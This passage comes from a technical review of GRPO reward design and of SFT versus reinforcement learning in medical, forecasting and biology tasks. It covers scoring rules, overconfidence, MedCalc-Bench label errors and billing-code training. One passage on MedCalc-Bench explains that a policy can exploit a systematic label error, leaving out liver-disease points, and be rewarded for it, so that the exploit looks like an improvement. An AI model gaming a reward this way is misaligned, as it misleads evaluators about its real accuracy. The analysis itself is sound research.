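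The half credit for 175 has no effect here because it happens to equal the group's mean. In a worse group, where the other four answers earn nothing, an answer that earns 0.5 would get a large advantage of +2.00. A perfect dose in its place would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount that the rule was meant to apply.

### One wild answer

If the policy adds a zero, so that the last answer is 2,250 instead of 300, the graded rewards don't change. But when the reward is minus the error, the advantages become +0.55, +0.52, +0.48, +0.45 and −2.00. The outlier inflates the standard deviation so much that GRPO reinforces a dose of 150 almost as strongly as the correct one. The continuous score in the last column still separates the two doses, with +1.76 for 225 and −0.51 for 150.

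Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REATS*, ran into this problem when they trained a small language model to decide how much weight each of several forecasting models should get. The raw signal was δ, the gap between the squared error of the model's mixture and that of the best possible mixture. They compared minus δ with three bounded rewards:

- **Linear**, max(0, 1 − 20δ), is zero for every gap above 0.05, so it can't distinguish bad answers from terrible ones.
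- **Exponential**, exp(−20δ), has the same weakness in a milder form. At a gap of 0.5 it is already down to 0.00005.
- **Reciprocal**, 1/(1 + 20δ), is still 0.09 at that gap and is also steep near zero, where the policy has to choose between good answers.

The reciprocal reward gave the lowest forecasting error on both data sets in this comparison. Rescaling the reward would not have helped, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any linear change. Plain GRPO with the reciprocal reward also beat DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, but Zhang and colleagues gave those variants minus δ as their reward. The result therefore shows that a good reward can matter more than the choice of variant, but it does not show that the variants are worse than plain GRPO.

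### Errors of 1 and 2, or of 100 and 200

If the reward is minus the error, two answers with errors of 1 and 2 have a mean reward of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Errors of 100 and 200 give the same advantages, because the mean is −150 and the standard deviation is 50. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. In larger groups, the advantages preserve the relative spacing of the errors but not their overall size.

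This division means that it makes no difference whether a data set gives doses in grams or milligrams. But a patient for whom the policy is already accurate to within a unit or two influences training as much as one for whom it is off by a hundred. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 and ±50, and quantities that happen to have large values would dominate training. Dividing each error by a clinically acceptable tolerance before computing the reward avoids both problems, but someone has to set a tolerance for every quantity. Percentage errors don't need tolerances, but they become very large when the true value is close to zero. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, suggest this is one reason percentage error worked less well than squared error in their rewards.

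### GRIP: other sampling and other weights

Zhou and colleagues trained Time-R1, a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads past values of a series such as electricity load or wind power, reasons about them in text and writes out the next values. Its main reward converts the forecast's squared error into a number between 0 and 1. Smaller rewards cover the trend, the seasonal pattern, and the peaks and troughs.

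They argue that GRPO suits right-or-wrong tasks better than graded ones such as forecasting. When all the forecasts in a group are mediocre, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage. The policy may then learn safe habits such as copying recent values or predicting a flat line. Their alternative, group-based relative importance for policy optimization (GRIP), changes two steps of GRPO.

The first change is to sampling. For each prompt the policy generates 48 forecasts, and GRIP trains on 16 of them. One version draws three forecasts, keeps the best and repeats this 16 times. If one forecast in ten is good, 27 per cent of those kept will be good. A second version sorts the forecasts into clusters by reward and samples from every cluster, so some poor forecasts remain for contrast.

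The other change is to the weights. GRPO gives every answer in a group of *G* the weight 1/*G*, while GRIP uses

$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\; r_i - \bar r) + \lambda}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}\big[\max(0,\; r_j - \bar r) + \lambda\big]}$$

where *r̄* is the group's mean reward and λ is a small constant. Applied to the five doses above with the graded rule, this formula gives 225 and 200 a weight of nearly one half each and the other three almost nothing. GRIP thus learns mainly from above-average answers and does little to make bad ones less likely.

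GRIP still divides by the standard deviation, so its advantages do not reflect the size of errors. The best answer in a mediocre group still has a positive advantage, and GRIP gives it more weight than before. Only the wider sampling addresses Zhou and colleagues' complaint, because it makes the group more likely to contain a good forecast.

In their comparison, GRIP with clusters learned faster than GRPO and finished slightly ahead. GRIP generates three times as many forecasts as it trains on, which may explain part of that lead. The evidence for reinforcement learning in general is much stronger. On the three data sets in their ablation, the model trained only with SFT had more than twice the squared error of the full version.

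### Scoring a probability

Similar patients can have different recorded values, and the best prediction then depends on the reward. If three similar patients received doses of 150, 150 and 300, the best single prediction is 200 under a squared-error reward, although none of them received that dose, and 150 under an absolute-error reward or a 25-unit band. In such cases it may be more useful to predict a probability, such as the chance that an infection is viral, even though the data record only whether each patient turned out to have a virus.

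A scoring rule turns a predicted probability and the outcome into a score. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Two common examples are the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Better predictions have lower Brier scores, so the Brier score needs a minus sign when used as a reward.

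Paying the forecaster the probability it gave to the actual outcome may look just as reasonable, but this linear reward is not proper. Suppose 70 per cent of patients with certain symptoms have a virus. The average rewards for three possible predictions are:

| Predicted probability | Linear reward | Minus the Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 (true) | 0.58 | −0.210 | −0.61 |
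| 0.95 | 0.68 | −0.273 | −0.93 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are best at a stated probability of 0.70. The linear reward keeps rising with the stated probability and would reach its maximum, a reward of 0.70, if the forecaster were always certain.

### A reward that pays for overconfidence

Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, used a linear reward without describing it as one. They trained Gemma 3, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to estimate from the details of a patient's first visit to a Nigerian clinic whether the illness was viral. If *p* is the predicted probability of a virus and *y* is 1 for viral and 0 for non-viral cases, their reward is

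$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{m}{2} + 1\right), \qquad m = (2y-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since ½(tanh(*m*/2) + 1) equals 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), the logarithm and the exponential cancel. *R* is simply *p* for a viral case and 1 − *p* for a non-viral one.

Most of the trained model's predictions were near 0.05 or 0.95, as the table above would suggest. Luebbert and colleagues attribute these extremes to the reward and propose a different one for future work. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is probably not the cause. With a linear reward, a group's scores are equally spread out whether or not the patient has a virus, so the division favours neither outcome. Removing it would still leave the incentive to exaggerate.

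GRPO raised accuracy from 26 to 68 per cent. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random viral case above a random non-viral one, rose from 0.42 to 0.66. The original model's accuracy was so low because it called nearly every patient viral, when only 481 of the 1,829 cases were. Calling every patient non-viral would have been right 74 per cent of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical method for tables of data, reached 79 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 0.84.

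### GRPO and random outcomes

GRPO can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, rewarded models with the logarithmic score and found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation caused the overconfidence.

A group of two answers shows why. Suppose the true chance of a virus is again 70 per cent, the answers are 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is minus the Brier score. Both answers are equally far from the truth. The reward for 0.8 is 0.12 higher than for 0.6 if the patient has a virus and 0.28 lower if not, so both answers have the same average reward, −0.22. After division by the standard deviation, however, the advantage of 0.8 is +1 if the patient has a virus and −1 if not, which averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The same happens when the answers are 0.8 and 0.9, and so on up to the highest probability the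 model can give.

For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec derived an approximate formula for the average advantage of a prediction *p̂*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A] \approx \frac{q\,\big(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} + \frac{(1-q)\big(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

Here *q* is the true probability, and *r*(*p̂*, 1) and *r*(*p̂*, 0) are the rewards if the event does or doesn't happen. In each case, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is the small constant in GRPO's denominator. Without the two denominators, this would be the true advantage. Once the policy's predictions are mostly above 0.5, σ₀ exceeds σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for being confident and wrong.

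They tested this in two experiments. In a simulation, questions belonged to 20 categories, each with its own true probability. In the other experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, predicted from real laboratory data whether suppressing a certain gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies:

| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
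|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up predicting 0.01 or 0.99 for every category. Accuracy hardly differed between the methods because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so reporting accuracy alone would not reveal these extreme predictions. The figure for the gene experiment may overstate what a careful developer would see, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late version of the GRPO model to see where training was heading, even though its validation reward had begun to fall early in the run.

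In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. They showed that GRPO with a proper score pulls the policy towards a distorted target, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs. If half of a large group answers 0.6 and half 0.8, the spreads in the virus example are 0.06 and 0.14, and the target becomes 0.84 instead of 0.70. The target rises as the policy's answers rise. With several outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the prediction or shift probability from one outcome to another. When Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train a larger model to forecast real events, dividing by the standard deviation worsened its probability scores but left its accuracy largely unchanged.

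*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also adopts the correction, training with a Brier reward and subtracting only the mean. But removing the division can't create an incentive that the reward lacks. When *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) removed the division and trained for correct answers alone, accuracy rose, but the model's confidence became a poorer guide to which of its answers were right.

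Researchers agree less about what causes overconfidence in general. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) attributes it to GRPO's cap on probability ratios, its KL penalty and its use of the same advantage for every token in an answer. Bereket and Leskovec found the cap harmless, but they measured the probabilities a model writes down, whereas *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* measures the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Rewarding calibration does not always work either. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLCR, a method designed to improve calibration, still pushed a model's stated confidence to extremes.

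### Medical calculation

Questions that use medical calculators have definite answers, so they avoid the difficulty of random outcomes. MedCalc-Bench covers 55 of these calculators. A model reads a patient's notes, picks out the relevant values and computes a result such as creatinine clearance or a risk score. The benchmark normally accepts answers within 5 per cent of the correct value for formulas and requires an exact match for scores based on rules.

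Two groups trained small models on it with GRPO. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded only exact matches. Wang and colleagues designed a more elaborate reward for their model, MedCalc-R1.

| Starting model | Original | SFT only | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B (Lin and colleagues) | 9.7% | 37.8% | 41.3% | 52.0% |
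| Qwen2.5 3B (Wang and colleagues) | 12.5% | 40.7% | – | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (Wang and colleagues) | 4.8% | 33.7% | – | 42.4% |

Scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1, which neither group trained, scored 48 per cent in Lin and colleagues' tests and 74 per cent in Wang and colleagues', probably in part because Lin and colleagues counted only exact matches.

Rewarding only exact matches worked better for Lin and colleagues than its strictness would suggest. It worked poorly on conversions between equivalent drug doses, where GRPO alone left accuracy at 7.5 per cent, while SFT followed by GRPO reached 80 per cent. Their final model often equalled or beat OpenAI's o3-mini, a much stronger general model, on formulas that the training data covered, but o3-mini stayed clearly ahead on risk and severity scores that the training data did not cover.

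MedCalc-R1's answer reward combines a tolerance band with a continuous score. An answer inside the accepted range earns 2 and one outside it loses 3, and both also receive exp(−error). For the patient with a creatinine clearance of 10.018, an answer of 10.0 earns 2.98 and one of 12.76 earns −2.94. Because GRPO subtracts the mean, only the gap of 5 between inside and outside and the continuous score affect training. The continuous score uses the same scale for every quantity, so for a true value of 200, an answer of 195 is inside the range but gets a bonus of only 0.007, and the reward is in effect a plain band. The policy earns a further 1 if another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, accepts the formula it wrote down, and −1 if not.

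Accuracy in this study depended heavily on the design of the reward. When Wang and colleagues used plain bands and varied the tolerance from 0.001 to 10, accuracy on questions with decimal answers stayed between 22 and 26 per cent. With the combined reward, it reached 38 per cent. On the full benchmark, removing the formula check cut accuracy from 51.3 to 46.9 per cent, and removing the combined answer reward cut it to 46.3 per cent. Without either, GRPO reached 39.6 per cent, slightly less than SFT alone. Training also lowered accuracy in one category, questions on severity scores, from 16 per cent for the original 3B model to 9 per cent for MedCalc-R1.

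### Which algorithm, and how far the gains carry

Wang and colleagues also tested GRPO against PPO, REINFORCE++ and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the other answers in its group. RLOO did best on the benchmark as a whole, with GRPO second. On types of calculation absent from the training data, GRPO scored 10.6 per cent, REINFORCE++ 10.2, RLOO 9.8 and PPO 8.5.

Wang and colleagues attribute this order to how each algorithm works, but the differences are too small to support that explanation. The four percentages are consistent with a test of 246 questions, on which GRPO would have answered 26 correctly and PPO 21. The algorithm printed in *MEDCALC-R1* subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With five answers per group, RLOO's advantages are then exactly 1.25 times GRPO's, so the two methods differ only in the size of their updates. All four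 scores are far below the 51 per cent on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of familiar calculations.

CalcQA, a set of 100 questions on rule-based medical calculations, provided a test from another source. Accuracy rose from 19 to 24 per cent for the 1.5B model and from 24 to 27 per cent for the 3B model. These gains of five and three questions are well within what chance could produce. The comparison is also with the original models, so it doesn't separate the effect of GRPO from that of SFT.

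Training on more formulas did not solve the problem of transfer. Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, built a program that generates fictional patients for 709 calculations, mostly in Chinese, and computes the correct results. They trained with DAPO and gave a reward of 1 for an answer within 1 per cent of the correct result. Qwen2.5-32B improved from 25.4 to 40.8 per cent on new cases from the same program. The 7B model improved from 13.1 to 15.6 per cent on those cases and only from 9.7 to 11.5 per cent on MedCalc-Bench.

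Mao and colleagues also report that the 7B model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 16.7 to 20.0 per cent, and infer that medical training strengthened its general reasoning. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to one problem. The training data for that run also included 17,000 mathematics problems.

### What MedCalc-Bench measures

Some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code of all 55 calculators against medical sources and found about 20 errors. A misspelt variable name, "liver_diease", removed the points for liver disease from every patient's score on an index of chronic illness. Another calculator used a conversion factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches, where the current guideline has 2.4. Some of the corrections are only updates, such as replacing a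 liver score with a newer version.

Errors of this kind are worse for GRPO than random mistakes in the labels, which tend to average out. The misspelt name always has the same effect, so a policy can learn to leave out the liver points and be rewarded for it. On a test set with the same error, this would look like an improvement.

Krohn-Grimberghe also tried giving the model the formula in the prompt. Without any training, this raised the score of GLM-4.6V, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, from 51.9 to 81.5 per cent. Its successor GLM-4.7, tested on a quarter of the questions, rose from 36.0 to 85.5 per cent. GLM-4.6V may have used Python for some of its arithmetic even without the formulas. He concludes that the benchmark mostly tests memory for formulas and exact arithmetic, and that finding the right values in a patient's notes, the part closest to clinical reasoning, accounts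 for only 3 to 5 percentage points of its difficulty.

He is right that this beats every published result from reinforcement learning, but not for the reason he gives. The 74 per cent he credits to MedCalc-R1's training is the score of DeepSeek-R1 without that training in Wang and colleagues' table. The highest score for a trained model on his list was 71.4 per cent, from Qwen3-8B after GRPO on recalculated labels. That model was much smaller than the GLM models and took a different version of the test.

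Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the formulas that the 3B model wrote down. SFT raised the share of correct formulas from 12 to 54 per cent. GRPO added only 4 points to that share but raised the model's accuracy by almost 11 points. Most of the accuracy gain must therefore have come from applying formulas more reliably, and a hospital could get much of the same benefit by connecting the model to a calculator.

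## How much domain knowledge a model needs before GRPO

MedCalc-R1 had learned most of its formulas from SFT before GRPO began. GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes, so if the model lacks a field's facts or codes, most groups of sampled answers provide no training signal.

### The limit in theory and in practice

Ni, Tan and colleagues derived a formula for this limit in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025). Suppose the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and *Q* is the total probability that the starting model gives to right answers to a prompt. Under the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalised objective, that probability becomes *Q*\*:

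$$\frac{Q^*}{1-Q^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

Training thus multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor. When β is 0.2, the factor is about 148, which raises a success rate of 1 per cent to 60 per cent, but a rate of one in a million to only about one in 7,000. Training cannot raise *Q* if it starts at zero.

The formula alone doesn't support Ni and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO cannot discover new solutions for the settings developers use. With β at 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 72 billion, and the best policy would raise a success rate of one in a billion to 99 per cent. Without a KL term, there is no limit as long as *Q* is above zero.

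The practical barrier is sampling a correct answer. A run with 47,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt produces about 376,000 answers. If only one answer in a million is correct, the run will probably not produce any correct answers.

DPO's preference pairs can include a diagnosis that the model would never have given, so training does not depend on the model sampling it. But the policy can lower the DPO loss without learning to produce the preferred answer, as likelihood displacement shows.

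### Hospital billing codes

The clearest evidence that GRPO needs prior knowledge comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a Mayo Clinic-led study of billing codes. US hospitals assign each stay to one of more than 700 diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), which determine what the hospital is paid. The right code depends on the main diagnosis or procedure and the severity of any complications. Few patient notes or billing records are public, so a general model has probably seen little of either.

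The researchers used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, with 236,192 cases for training and 26,244 for testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To create the SFT data, they gave this same model each summary with its correct code and had it write a justification. The justifications followed sensible steps but often contained factual errors, so the codes were the main new information. During GRPO, the policy generated eight answers per case. The basic reward was 2 for the right code, with partial credit for getting only the diagnosis or only the severity right.

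GRPO failed without SFT. The untrained Qwen2.5 models quickly learned the required answer format but did not learn to produce correct codes. After SFT, GRPO worked, and the final accuracy depended on how many examples the SFT stage had used:

| SFT examples | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO | Right code among 8 answers, after SFT | Right code among 8 answers, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
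| 2,362 | – | 38.5% | – | 48.2% |
| 118,000 | 44.6% | 52.8% | 75.3% | 64.2% |
| 177,000 | 46.5% | 53.5% | 76.2% | 64.9% |
| 213,000 | 10.5% | 54.1% | 41.4% | 65.2% |
| 224,000 | 47.0% | 53.5% | 76.9% | 67.7% |

Accuracy after GRPO rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of SFT examples. Between the first two rows, each doubling added about 2.5 points. The rows don't isolate the effect of SFT, because the first run used only a fifth of the data and more passes of SFT, and in the other rows each case used for SFT left one fewer for GRPO. The researchers also left the last GRPO result out of their trend because they considered the run too short.

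GRPO can correct a model's answer format if the model has already learned the codes. The model trained on 213,000 SFT examples scored only 10.5 per cent after SFT because it often broke the format, and GRPO raised its score to 54.1 per cent. GRPO could not help the untrained models, which could learn the format but had not learned the codes.

Changing the algorithm mattered much less. Starting from a model trained on 2,362 SFT examples, the researchers tried different rewards, loss functions and selections of cases, but none raised accuracy above 40.4 per cent. Penalising the policy for naming the code before its reasoning lowered accuracy to 35.5 per cent, which suggests that the task depends more on recall than on step-by-step reasoning. The best model overall reached 54.8 per cent, slightly above the 53.9 per cent achieved by an earlier classifier that gave no reasons. All the tests used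 cases from the same database as the training data.

This study also tested DPO, on a small scale, on cases the model could not solve. At intervals during GRPO, the researchers collected cases for which every answer was wrong and had the current model write a justification for the correct code. Extra SFT on these justifications brought final accuracy to 39.3 per cent. DPO, with the justification as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one, reduced it to 29.3 per cent. Including the correct code in a preference pair was therefore not enough to raise accuracy. However, the researchers report only one DPO setting and did not check whether the preferred answers had become less likely.

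### Diagnosis codes

In a related task, a model must list every International Classification of Diseases (ICD) diagnosis and procedure code that applies to a hospital stay. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for this task on MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. The GRPO stage rewarded each list of codes according to its F1-score. They reported results as micro-F1, which pools all the codes, so common codes count for more than rare ones.

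| Test | Best prompt, no training | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | PLM-ICD, a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, 50 most common codes | 18.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 68.1 |
| MIMIC-III, all codes | 5.7 | 45.8 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
| MIMIC-IV, 50 most common codes | 11.7 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 73.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, all codes | 3.0 | 52.0 | 58.6 | 59.6 |

SFT brought by far the largest gain in every row. GRPO added less than 1.1 points on the common codes but 6.6 to 10.7 points on the full lists, where SFT had left more room for improvement. Some of SFT's gain came from learning the output format, because the untrained model often wrote invalid codes or put them in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues did not try GRPO without SFT, so their results do not show how much SFT was necessary.

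GRPO did less for rare codes. On the full MIMIC-III list, macro-F1, which counts every code equally, rose only from 17.4 to 19.4, while PLM-ICD scored 28.3. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, macro-F1 on MIMIC-IV fell from 11.8 to 10.8, although micro-F1 improved. GRPO can reinforce a rare code only after the language model has written it, whereas a classifier such as PLM-ICD gives every code a score.

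### New abilities or sharper sampling

In the billing study, GRPO raised accuracy but usually reduced the share of cases in which at least one of eight answers was right. With 118,000 SFT examples, that share fell from 75.3 to 64.2 per cent. The policy concentrated on fewer answers, which were right more often, but it stopped giving some correct answers that it had previously given occasionally. This trade-off is reasonable for billing because a hospital submits one code.

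This pattern fits the conclusion in *DeepSeekMath* that GRPO adds no fundamental abilities. Ni and colleagues cite later work by Yue and colleagues with the same conclusion. But nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new.

To control this, Ni and colleagues trained small transformers of about 45 million parameters from scratch on artificial puzzles. The model had to replace each character in a short string according to a fixed table, or move the first character to the end. They pretrained each model on 67 million examples, varying the share that came from an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, then used 2,000 examples for SFT and 1,000 for GRPO. The unfamiliar puzzles had more or fewer steps, longer or shorter strings, a new alphabet, or a combination of the two operations.

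Models that saw none of the unfamiliar puzzles in pretraining usually solved none of them, even after GRPO on exactly those puzzles. When 2.5 per cent of the pretraining data combined the two operations, the models solved about 75 per cent of the combined puzzles before GRPO, and GRPO then raised this by up to 10 percentage points. For puzzles with three steps instead of one or two, GRPO added 8 to 39 points, and the gains were larger with more exposure in pretraining.

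In one partial exception, models pretrained only on two- and three-step puzzles solved no one-step puzzles at first, but GRPO raised their success rate by about 6 points. Every longer puzzle includes single steps, so the models already had the necessary skill but had not learned to stop after one step.

Ni and colleagues also applied GRPO to existing models, and the gains varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B gained 31.2 points on a mathematics test and 5.2 on PharmDB, a set of drug questions. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points on the mathematics test and 16.7 on PharmDB. The researchers attribute the variation to differences in pretraining, but how well the prompt format suited each model could also contribute.

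These experiments don't settle the dispute, because their models were small and their GRPO runs were short. Each update changes the answers that the policy will produce next, so a longer run could reach, through intermediate steps, answers that were out of reach at the start. A falling success rate over eight answers doesn't rule this out, because a policy can give less varied answers to some problems while learning to solve others.

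### Supplying what the model lacks

The most direct remedy is to teach the model the field's facts before GRPO. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to the 178 official clinical guidelines of Brazil's public health system. Four language models rewrote the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles, and questions with answers, expanding 5.4 million tokens to about 70 million for continued pretraining. The GRPO stage then used true-or-false statements about half of the guidelines, with 16 answers per statement and no KL penalty. An answer received the reward only if its verdict was right and its reasoning had at least 50 words.

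| Training | True-or-false statements | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| SFT only | 62.1% | 29.4% |
| GRPO only | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Continued pretraining | 71.1% | 86.3% |
| Continued pretraining, then SFT | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Continued pretraining, then GRPO | 83.9% | 85.4% |

GRPO added 4.8 points on the true-or-false test without continued pretraining and 12.8 points after it. Unlike with billing codes, a model that guesses on this test still gets about half of the verdicts right, so most groups contain both right and wrong answers and GRPO has a signal to learn from. But many of the rewards go to reasoning that reached the right verdict by luck.

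On open questions, continued pretraining produced nearly all of the improvement, and GRPO slightly lowered the score. The test questions covered guidelines that were not used for GRPO, but the pretraining data included rewritten versions of them. The scores therefore measure recall of pretraining texts, not how well the model would handle a new guideline.

Letting the model look up the guidelines worked at least as well as training it to memorise them. Without further training, the original model judged 90.0 per cent of the statements correctly when Abonizio and colleagues gave it passages found by keyword search, and it answered 86.7 per cent of the open questions when the search was based on meaning. Keyword search combined with continued pretraining and GRPO reached 95.3 per cent on the statements. Without GRPO, the score was only 73.9 per cent, apparently because the pretrained model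 relied on its memory more than on the retrieved passages.

Another remedy is to put the correct answer into the group. *S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that read images. If every answer in a group fails, the method replaces one with the reference answer and gives it a reward of 1. In a group of five, the mean reward is then 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the reference answer has an advantage of +2 and each of the four wrong answers has −0.5. If at least one answer succeeds, the method is ordinary GRPO.

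On the first update, this raises the probability of the reference answer as SFT would, with a weight set by its advantage, and lowers the probability of the model's own wrong answers. As the policy improves, fewer groups contain only wrong answers, so the method gradually becomes GRPO.

In a test on chest X-ray reports, GRPO alone barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's BLEU-1 score, which measures how many words a report shares with the radiologist's version. The score went from 0.116 to 0.118. S-GRPO raised it to 0.338, about the same as SFT alone (0.340) and SFT followed by GRPO (0.338). S-GRPO also preserved the model's general ability better than SFT did. On MMMU, a general test with images, the model scored 51.2 per cent before training, 41.1 per cent after SFT and 52.1 per cent after S-GRPO. However, shared words are weak evidence that a report is clinically right, and S-GRPO needs a complete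 reference answer for every case.

Other methods reveal only part of the answer. In *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) start each training answer with the opening words of the correct one and shorten this opening as training proceeds. Their method scored 0.334 on the same X-ray test. For diagnosis codes, Wang and colleagues added some of the codes that an earlier version of the model had missed to the training prompts, and removed these hints for testing. On the full MIMIC-III list, this raised macro-F1 from 19.4 to 20.0 and left micro-F1 almost unchanged.

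### Dividing a budget between SFT and GRPO

The billing study's results support a large share of SFT, but its test cases resembled its training cases. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested their models on unfamiliar biology. They trained more than 100 models, most of them versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, connected to other networks that process DNA, gene activity or protein data.

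In the DNA task, a model had to name the disease that a mutation contributes to, and the unfamiliar cases involved new molecular pathways. In the gene-activity task, it had to choose the best drug target from five genes, and the unfamiliar cases came from a liver cancer absent from the training data. For one experiment, the researchers fixed the total at eight passes over the data and varied the split. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

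| SFT passes | GRPO passes | DNA, familiar | DNA, new pathways | Drug targets, familiar | Drug targets, new disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 84.2% | 61.8% | 72.2% | 66.2% |
| 1 | 7 | 89.9% | 74.6% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 87.9% | 73.1% | 63.9% | 56.6% |
| 8 | 0 | 89.1% | 71.3% | 86.1% | 56.8% |

One to three passes of SFT followed by GRPO gave the best results on unfamiliar cases. SFT alone did best on familiar drug targets, but on the new disease it scored more than 20 points below the best split between SFT and GRPO. A second model, Gemma 4 E2B, also did best on unfamiliar cases after two or three passes of SFT.

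A GRPO pass takes much more computation than an SFT pass, so the splits being compared don't use equal amounts of computation. Splits with few GRPO passes may also look worse than they should. In a separate run on drug targets, the first GRPO pass cut Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on familiar cases from 87.5 to 62.5 per cent, and later passes recovered only part of the loss. The gains from GRPO look even larger on proteins, but the paper reports one of them as 0.08 in its text and 0.27 in its table, so the DNA and drug-target figures are safer to rely on.

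GRPO without SFT worked surprisingly well for choosing drug targets. The untrained model chose correctly about 20 per cent of the time, no better than chance with five candidates, and GRPO alone raised this to 72.2 per cent on familiar diseases. A model that guesses among five options will get at least one of eight answers right for 83 per cent of prompts, but with 700 equally likely billing codes it would do so for only about 1 per cent. GRPO therefore needs a model that starts with a reasonable chance of producing the right answer, and when there are few options, guessing is enough. The model can then learn from the rewards which options are right, so GRPO can add some knowledge.

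How much SFT is needed also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a little SFT that taught only the form of the answers was enough to prepare a 1-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning on a reasoning task. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns against too much SFT before reinforcement learning and reports that early SFT checkpoints can be better starting points. Billing codes are different because SFT has to teach the model the codes themselves.

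Continued pretraining helped in biology too. After Fesser and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 200,000 general biology documents, its accuracy on the new disease rose from 56.9 to 71.8 per cent with SFT alone and from 69.2 to 75.4 per cent with SFT and GRPO. SFT also needed more trainable capacity than GRPO. In the drug-target task, SFT worked best with LoRA matrices of rank 256, while rank 16 was enough for GRPO.

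*When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) tested 42 checkpoints from this research with the real DNA input and with input computed from shuffled DNA. SFT and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, but more accurate models did not consistently gain more from the real DNA. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the gene and pathway names in the prompt.

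## Direct comparisons of DPO and GRPO on specialised tasks

Most studies of DPO or GRPO in specialised fields compare one of the two with SFT. Gains from separate studies do not show which method is better, because the models, data and tests all differ. A few research groups have trained the same models with both methods, usually from the same SFT checkpoint, and they disagree about which method performs better.

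### Fertility treatment at one hospital

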